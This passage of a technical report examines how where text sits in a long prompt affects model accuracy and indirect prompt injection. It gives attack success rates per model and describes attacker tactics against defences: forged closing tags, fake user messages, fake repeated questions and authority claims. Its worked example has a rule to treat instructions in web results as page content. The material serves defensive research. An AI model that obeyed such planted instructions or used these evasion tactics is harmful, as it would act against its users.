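Attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time when the agent read the planted surface first, and 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% of the time when it came second, third and last. The first rate is about one and a half times the average of the others, but the margins of error overlap. Because so few attacks worked, a real advantage of that size would probably have gone undetected. The result rules out a collapse like the one in Rashidi's raw scores, at least for this task, but it is compatible with a modest advantage for early text.

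In another of their tests, GPT-5.4 followed planted instructions less often when a coding task combined more jobs. It followed 23.8% of the planted instructions it read in tasks with a single job, 12.2% in tasks with two or three, and 10.7% in tasks with four or five. This fits Rashidi's idea that other work can crowd out a planted instruction, although the number of jobs is not the same as the step at which the agent reads the text.

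A better test of timing would use a task with a high success rate and keep the surface and wording of the planted text fixed. The experimenter would add neutral tool results before the planted text in some runs and after the task's last step in others, then count only the runs in which the agent read the planted text. If success still fell as the text came later, neither unread text nor a change of surface could explain the drop.

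### Where to look first

The evidence supports extra scrutiny of the ends of documents and tool results, and of text the agent has reason to treat as guidance, such as README and TODO files in a coding project. On a website, the section the agent opened to find its answer deserves more scrutiny than the material around it. Early tool results are the next priority, mainly because the agent is more likely to read them.

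Defenders should test these priorities on their own agent rather than rely on a model to predict where it or another model is weak. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict which places would be most vulnerable in each task. In the tool-use tasks, its first choice succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 53% for a fixed ranking based on earlier results. GPT-5.4 did better at some points in the workflow tasks but had no reliable advantage.

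Checking only the position where planted instructions succeed most often would achieve little. If a filter removed every instruction at the end of GPT-4o's tool results, an attacker could move to the middle, where attacks succeed 40.1% of the time, compared with 51.2% at the end. In *LongPIBench*, instructions planted in a code review succeeded in 53% of cases even at the least effective position.

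Rashidi points out that cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 12 of the 18 successful attacks. That share comes from an experiment that planted equal numbers of attacks at every step, and the agent never reached most of those at the later steps. An attacker who knew about the filter would target the second result. In the four tasks that involved reading files, the second call was already more dangerous than the first, with three successful attacks compared with two.

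The choice of model matters more than any of these positions. Guo and colleagues used the same planted wording across eight agents, with these success rates when the agent read it:

| Model | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
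| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | Not tested | 43.6% |

An attack success rate of zero applies only to the wording and tasks tested, so it doesn't show that a model is safe. Three standard attacks on GPT-5.4 all failed in 30 tool-use tests. When Guo and colleagues changed the wording but kept the planted instructions in the same places, a third of the attacks succeeded.

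GPT-5.6 had almost no failures in this table, but planted text succeeded against it 61% of the time on average across the four *LongPIBench* tasks. With nothing planted, the model gave the result the attacker wanted in 8% of cases. The planted text in *LongPIBench* claimed to come from someone with authority over the task, such as conference organizers, and asked for a favourable judgement of the document. Guo and colleagues' attacks instead asked for separate actions, such as sending money, which are probably easier to recognize as unrelated to the task.

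Defences can also fail when the document gets longer. Liu, Jia and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers had trained to ignore planted instructions. The attack never succeeded when the model reviewed only a paper's abstract, but it succeeded 78% of the time with the full paper. A second defence, designed to find and remove the planted text, let through 13% of attacks with the abstract and 45% with the full paper.

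Filters that only flag attacks did no better. Liu, Jia and colleagues tried nine detectors on the paper reviews. Three flagged every clean paper, and two missed every attack. Cutting the documents into smaller pieces reduced missed attacks but caused more false alarms. Using such a detector to check the end of a document more strictly than the rest would also cause more false alarms there.

Structured tool results may offer some protection. Mou and colleagues found that planted instructions succeeded much more often when a tool returned free text than when it returned the same material in a structured format such as JSON, which labels each field. The labels may help the model treat the contents as data, but some attacks still succeeded.

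An attacker can also keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people, who could see the agents' full conversations, made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if it caused a harmful action and hid it from the user. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

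## Where to place trusted material

Developers can choose where a web page goes in the prompt relative to their rules, reference documents and the user's question, even though they can't control what the page contains. Rearranging these parts usually takes little effort. Other remedies for position effects are to run the model several times, correct its attention or retrain it.

### The question before and after the documents

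When the question comes after the documents, a decoder-only model can't use it while processing them. Liu and colleagues tried putting the question both before and after the documents.

Repeating the question made every model nearly perfect on lists of identifiers, at every length. The 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo made no errors with 300 pairs. Without the repeated question, the worst score was 45.6%.

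Repetition barely helped on questions about Wikipedia passages. Accuracy rose slightly when the answering passage came first and fell slightly when it was anywhere else. One possible reason is that a model given an identifier in advance only has to find an exact match, while a model given a question in advance still has to identify which of several relevant passages answers it.

Repeating instructions may help more than repeating questions, since MMMT-IF found that compliance rose sharply when every requirement was restated at the end of the context. Both experiments used old models, so neither result predicts how much a current model would gain.

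### What the vendors recommend

The three largest vendors all publish advice on ordering long prompts:

| Guidance | Recommended order | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, current Claude models | Documents first, then instructions, examples and question | Not given |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | Instructions both before and after the documents | Not given |
| Google, Gemini models | Question after all other material | Not given |
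| Google, Gemini 3 | Documents, then the task, then restrictions | Not given |

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* applies its advice to inputs of more than about 20,000 tokens and states that following it improves performance across all models. An earlier version of the advice said that putting the question at the end could improve responses by up to 30% in tests, especially with several complex documents. The 30% figure is the largest gain, so developers can't use it to predict the gain from a typical prompt.

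OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* reports that instructions placed both above and below the documents worked better than instructions in only one of those places. If developers include them only once, it recommends putting them above, the opposite of Anthropic's advice. GPT-4.1 doesn't reason before answering, so the result may not apply to newer OpenAI models.

Google's *Long context* recommends putting the question last in most cases, especially when the context is long. Google also warns that Gemini 3 may drop word limits, formatting rules and prohibitions that appear too early in a complex prompt.

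Anthropic and Google both advise putting the question after the documents, but the vendors disagree about where to put instructions. Their disagreement fits Eliav's finding that moving a block of rules helped some models and hurt others. Without published test results, a developer can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the tasks each vendor tried.

Switching models can also move instructions, even if nobody edits the prompt. OpenAI's Responses API adds top-level instructions after the input for GPT-6.2 and later models, according to the company's *Using GPT-6.2*. Developers who want reusable rules at the start have to put them in a developer message there.

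Anthropic also recommends asking the model to quote the relevant parts of long documents before it does the task. Anthropic (2023) had tested this technique with Claude's 100,000-token window, and had also tested adding examples of correctly answered questions about other parts of the document. Quoting may reduce position effects because it copies the evidence to the end of the context, wherever the original was. It uses extra output tokens, and the model still has to find the right passage to quote.

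### Why caching favours fixed text at the start

A model computes an internal state for each token in a prompt. Because of the causal mask, that state doesn't depend on anything later in the prompt. A provider can therefore use prompt caching, which means saving the states for the beginning of a prompt and reusing them when another request begins with exactly the same tokens. If something near the start changes, the provider can't reuse the saved states after it.

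For its models from GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to save text for 30 minutes and, on most of them, 0.1 times the price to reuse it. If ten requests share the same documents, the documents cost

1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15

times the price of processing them once, compared with 10 times without caching. On GPT-6.2, where reuse costs 0.05 times the normal price, the total falls to 1.7.

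These savings require the question to appear only after the documents. If ten users ask different questions and each question also appears before the documents, the model must process the documents again for each one. Repeating a 20-token question can then make the documents more than four times as expensive. There is no extra cost if the documents change with every question, as web results usually do.

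The same order is also cheaper with other vendors. Anthropic, which also caches prompts from the beginning, charges 0.025 to 0.1 times the normal price to reuse cached text, depending on the model. Google's *Context caching in Firebase AI Logic* advises putting large, common content at the beginning of the prompt.

Opening a system message with the current time can eliminate the saving from caching, because the message then starts differently in every request. OpenAI recommends putting such details at the end of the fixed material or in a later message. If the model answers much more accurately when a fixed document is near the end of the prompt, the developer has to decide whether the improvement is worth the higher price.

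### Combining answers from several orders

Software can try several orders and combine the answers instead of looking for the best order. Suppose passages A, B and C disagree about when a museum opens. The software sends the model the same question with the passages in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, so that each passage appears once in each position. If the model answers nine, ten and nine, the software reports nine.

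Taking the majority answer across several orders helps less when the model makes the same mistakes in every order. Suppose it is right 90% of the time when the best passage comes first, 70% when it comes second and 80% when it comes third. One random order gives 80% accuracy on average. If the errors are independent, at least two of the three answers will be right 90.2% of the time. But if moving the passage from second place to third, or from third to first, never makes a right answer wrong, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Three calls are then no more accurate than one call with a random order.

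Han and colleagues' figures for health questions imply that the models were right with both document orders on about 68% of questions and wrong with both on about 14%. On the rest, the answer changed with the order. If software accepted only the answers that agreed, about 83% of those would be right, compared with 77% for a random order over all the questions. Calling the model twice, once with each order, can therefore identify many unreliable answers, but it can't settle which document is right.

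Rotating eight sources through every place takes eight calls, and trying every order would take 40,320. Caching saves little, because each rotation changes the text from the first source onwards. Voting works best for short answers, because software can't easily take a majority of eight essays. It can, however, merge several rankings of the same list, a method known as permutation self-consistency.

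For a difficult question, a single call to a reasoning model may be a better use of the money, because reasoning reduced the position gap in Li and colleagues' passage test.

### Correcting the model's attention

Some methods use the model's attention weights to correct for position. Developers can apply these methods to open models but usually not to commercial ones, because vendors don't give customers access to the attention weights.

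In *Found in the Middle* (2024), Hsieh and colleagues treated the attention a document receives as a combination of its relevance and a bias from its position. Subtracting an estimate of that bias gives a better measure of relevance. Suppose documents in last place typically receive 8% of the attention and documents in the middle 1%. A last-place document that receives 9% is 1 percentage point above normal, while a middle document that receives 3% is 2 points above. The middle document looks more relevant after the correction, although it received less attention.

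Attention sorting, which Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed in 2023, reorders the documents in the context window. Software adds up the attention each document receives when the model generates the first word of its answer, moves the documents with the most attention to the end, and runs the model again. The original method repeats this several times, which makes it slow for long inputs.

In *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one round of sorting would be enough if the attention scores were corrected for position. They estimated the position bias separately for each prompt, using the documents that received little attention and so were probably irrelevant. Each input was about 28,000 tokens long and contained about 166 documents, only one of which had the answer. The table shows accuracy on 600 questions for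 two models based on Llama 2.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One sort with correction | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts | 95.5% | 70.7% |

The correction made no difference to the first model, because one ordinary sort had already moved the right document almost to the end. For the second model, which relies heavily on recent text, the correction raised accuracy by 8.7 points but closed only 37% of the accuracy gap between sorting once and sorting five times. Tang and colleagues chose each model's settings using the same questions on which they report results, so the gain could be smaller on new questions.

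The paper concludes that repeated sorting does more than remove position bias, but it doesn't measure the additional effect. Each new order may give the model another chance to notice a document it had missed. Both models are several generations old, and the test used a single relevant document. Retrieved passages often include strong distractors, which could also attract attention, and sorting would then move them to the end too.

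### Training with evidence in every position

If a model learns to favour positions that held useful information in training, developers can try to reduce that preference by spreading the useful information evenly through the training texts. Cuconasu and colleagues cite two 2024 projects, by He and colleagues and by An and colleagues, that fine-tuned language models this way.

Training retrievers on examples with evidence spread evenly across positions more than halved their sensitivity to position, but a chat model might improve less. The training requires access to the model's weights, a suitable set of questions and enough computing power. It adds no computation to each answer, so it is more attractive for a model that will handle millions of requests than for a single application.

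Examples in a prompt can also teach a model to prefer certain positions. In Li and colleagues' English multiple-choice test, adding five examples without reasoning raised the position gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. With five examples that included step-by-step reasoning, the gaps were 5.5 and 1.0 points. The researchers suspect that the correct answers in the examples were unevenly spread across the option letters. Trusted examples can therefore bias a model even when everything in them is correct.

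### Restating the user's task as a defence

Planted instructions tend to work best at the end of a document or tool result. Software can repeat the user's request after the document or tool result, so that the model reads trusted text last. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a web page that ends with an instruction to send an email, the model reads the repeated request for a summary after that instruction.

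Repeating the user's request after each tool call adds little overhead and helps against simple attacks. In AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, it roughly halved the attack success rate against GPT-4o. The agent also completed more of its ordinary tasks, perhaps because the reminder kept it working on the user's request.

Repeating the request can fail against attackers who adapt to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested this defence and 11 others against attackers who kept revising their text to get past each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, including this one.

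An attacker who expects the user's question to be repeated can plan for it. The attacker might write on a web page that the question will appear again below and that the model must send an email before answering. The repeated question then seems to confirm the attacker's text. The attacker could also end the page with a fake copy of the question that includes an extra request.

### Origin and permissions

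A text's position doesn't prove who wrote it, because anyone who controls part of the context can write text that appears to come from another part. For example, a web page can include a line that falsely marks the end of the search results, followed by a fake user message. The model receives only a sequence of tokens, without the software's record of which ones came from the page.

The software can label each text with its origin. Anthropic recommends wrapping each document in tags that include its source. An attacker who knows the tags can write a closing tag inside a web page, so the software should remove or alter anything in untrusted text that resembles one. It should also put web pages in tool results rather than in system or user messages, since training may give those messages more authority.

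Marking untrusted text helps a model recognize it but doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in it. In Guo and colleagues' coding tests, GPT-5.4 sometimes followed instructions planted in README files, even though the instructions arrived in a tool result.

Limits on an agent's permissions work even when the model is fooled. They add a third factor to the equation for planted instructions:

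P(harm) = P(read) × P(followed, if read) × P(permitted, if followed)

Repeating the user's task and marking origins both aim to reduce the second factor. Software outside the model controls the third. If an assistant has no tool for sending email, a planted instruction to send one can't succeed, wherever it appears. If the job requires email, the software can ask the user to confirm any address the user didn't provide.

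Permissions don't protect the content of an answer. A page can still cause the model to recommend a bad hotel or repeat a false price. Permissions also make the agent less convenient, and a user who has to approve every step may stop reading the requests.

### A worked prompt

Suppose a company has an assistant for business travel. An employee asks which hotels near a conference centre in Lyon are within the company's price limit. The prompt needs the developer's rules (2,000 tokens), the company's travel policy (10,000 tokens), eight web results (12,000 tokens in total) and the question. A reasonable order to start with is:

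| Place | Text | Written by | Same in every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System rules | Developer | Yes |
| 2 | Travel policy | Company | Yes |
| 3 | Question | Employee | No |
| 4 | Eight web results, shuffled | Strangers | No |
| 5 | Question again, with a short reminder of the rules | Employee and developer | No |

The system rules come first because they have the highest priority and never change. Under these rules, the model must take price limits from the policy and hotel details from the web results, and treat any instructions in those results as page content, not as commands.

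The policy comes next so that the provider can cache it. At OpenAI's standard cache prices, sending the rules, policy and web results ten times in quick succession costs as much as about 146,000 ordinary tokens. Moving the policy below the web results would raise that to about 224,000, because the provider could then reuse only the rules. If the policy were much longer, Anthropic's guidance would be to put it above the rules, which would cost no more because neither changes between requests.

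The employee's question comes before the web results so that the model can use it when processing them. This order doesn't increase the cost, because the results differ for each question and couldn't be reused anyway.

The software shuffles the web results because no planned order beat shuffling in Cuconasu and colleagues' tests. Shuffling also prevents an attacker who gets a page to the top of the search results from choosing its place in the prompt. Before shuffling, the software removes near-identical pages, since repetition can make a claim more persuasive. Adding many more results would probably help little. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of retrieved passages from 20 to 50, accuracy rose by only about 1.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% for Claude 1.3.

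The question also comes last, in a message separate from the web results. The reminder repeats only the most important rules, such as a ban on recommending hotels above the limit. It also includes an instruction to quote the relevant line of the policy before answering. The quote puts the limit close to the answer and lets the employee check it.

The assistant can search the web and read pages, but it can't book a room or send a message. If the company later adds booking, the software should show the hotel and price to the employee and wait for approval.

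### Testing the order by moving one source

The policy's position is the least certain choice. The policy is the most important source, but it is 12,000 tokens away from the final question. To test this, the developer can write 200 questions with known answers and run them with the policy in three places: before the first question, between the fourth and fifth web results, and just before the repeated question. The wording and order of everything else should stay the same. Running each question four times per position takes 2,400 calls.

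If 8% of answers change by chance between two runs, the best and worst positions would differ in accuracy by about 1.2 points on average even if position had no effect, and by more than 2.3 points about one time in twenty. So a 1-point gap would be no reason to move the policy. If accuracy were 5 points higher with the policy near the end, the company could decide whether the gain was worth paying about 50% more for input.

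The web results need a separate test, because a model might find the policy wherever it is placed but still miss a hotel's price. The developer can move the page with the correct price to first, fourth and eighth place among the other pages that the search returned. Using random pages instead would make the test too easy. If the model does worse when the page is in the middle, sending fewer results or allowing more reasoning is a better fix than trying to move the right page to a better position, because the software doesn't know in advance which page that is.

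To test security, the developer can plant an instruction in one web result, move that result through the same three places, and then repeat the test without the final copy of the question. The instruction should ask for something harmless but easy to detect, such as naming a particular architect. The testers should then read the whole prompt and rewrite the planted instruction to get around the prompt's defences, for example by imitating the repeated question.

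The developer should score separately whether the model answers correctly, whether it cites the policy and whether it obeys planted text. They should also repeat the tests whenever the model or the API changes, because an update like the one in GPT-6.2 can move the rules from one end of the context to the other.
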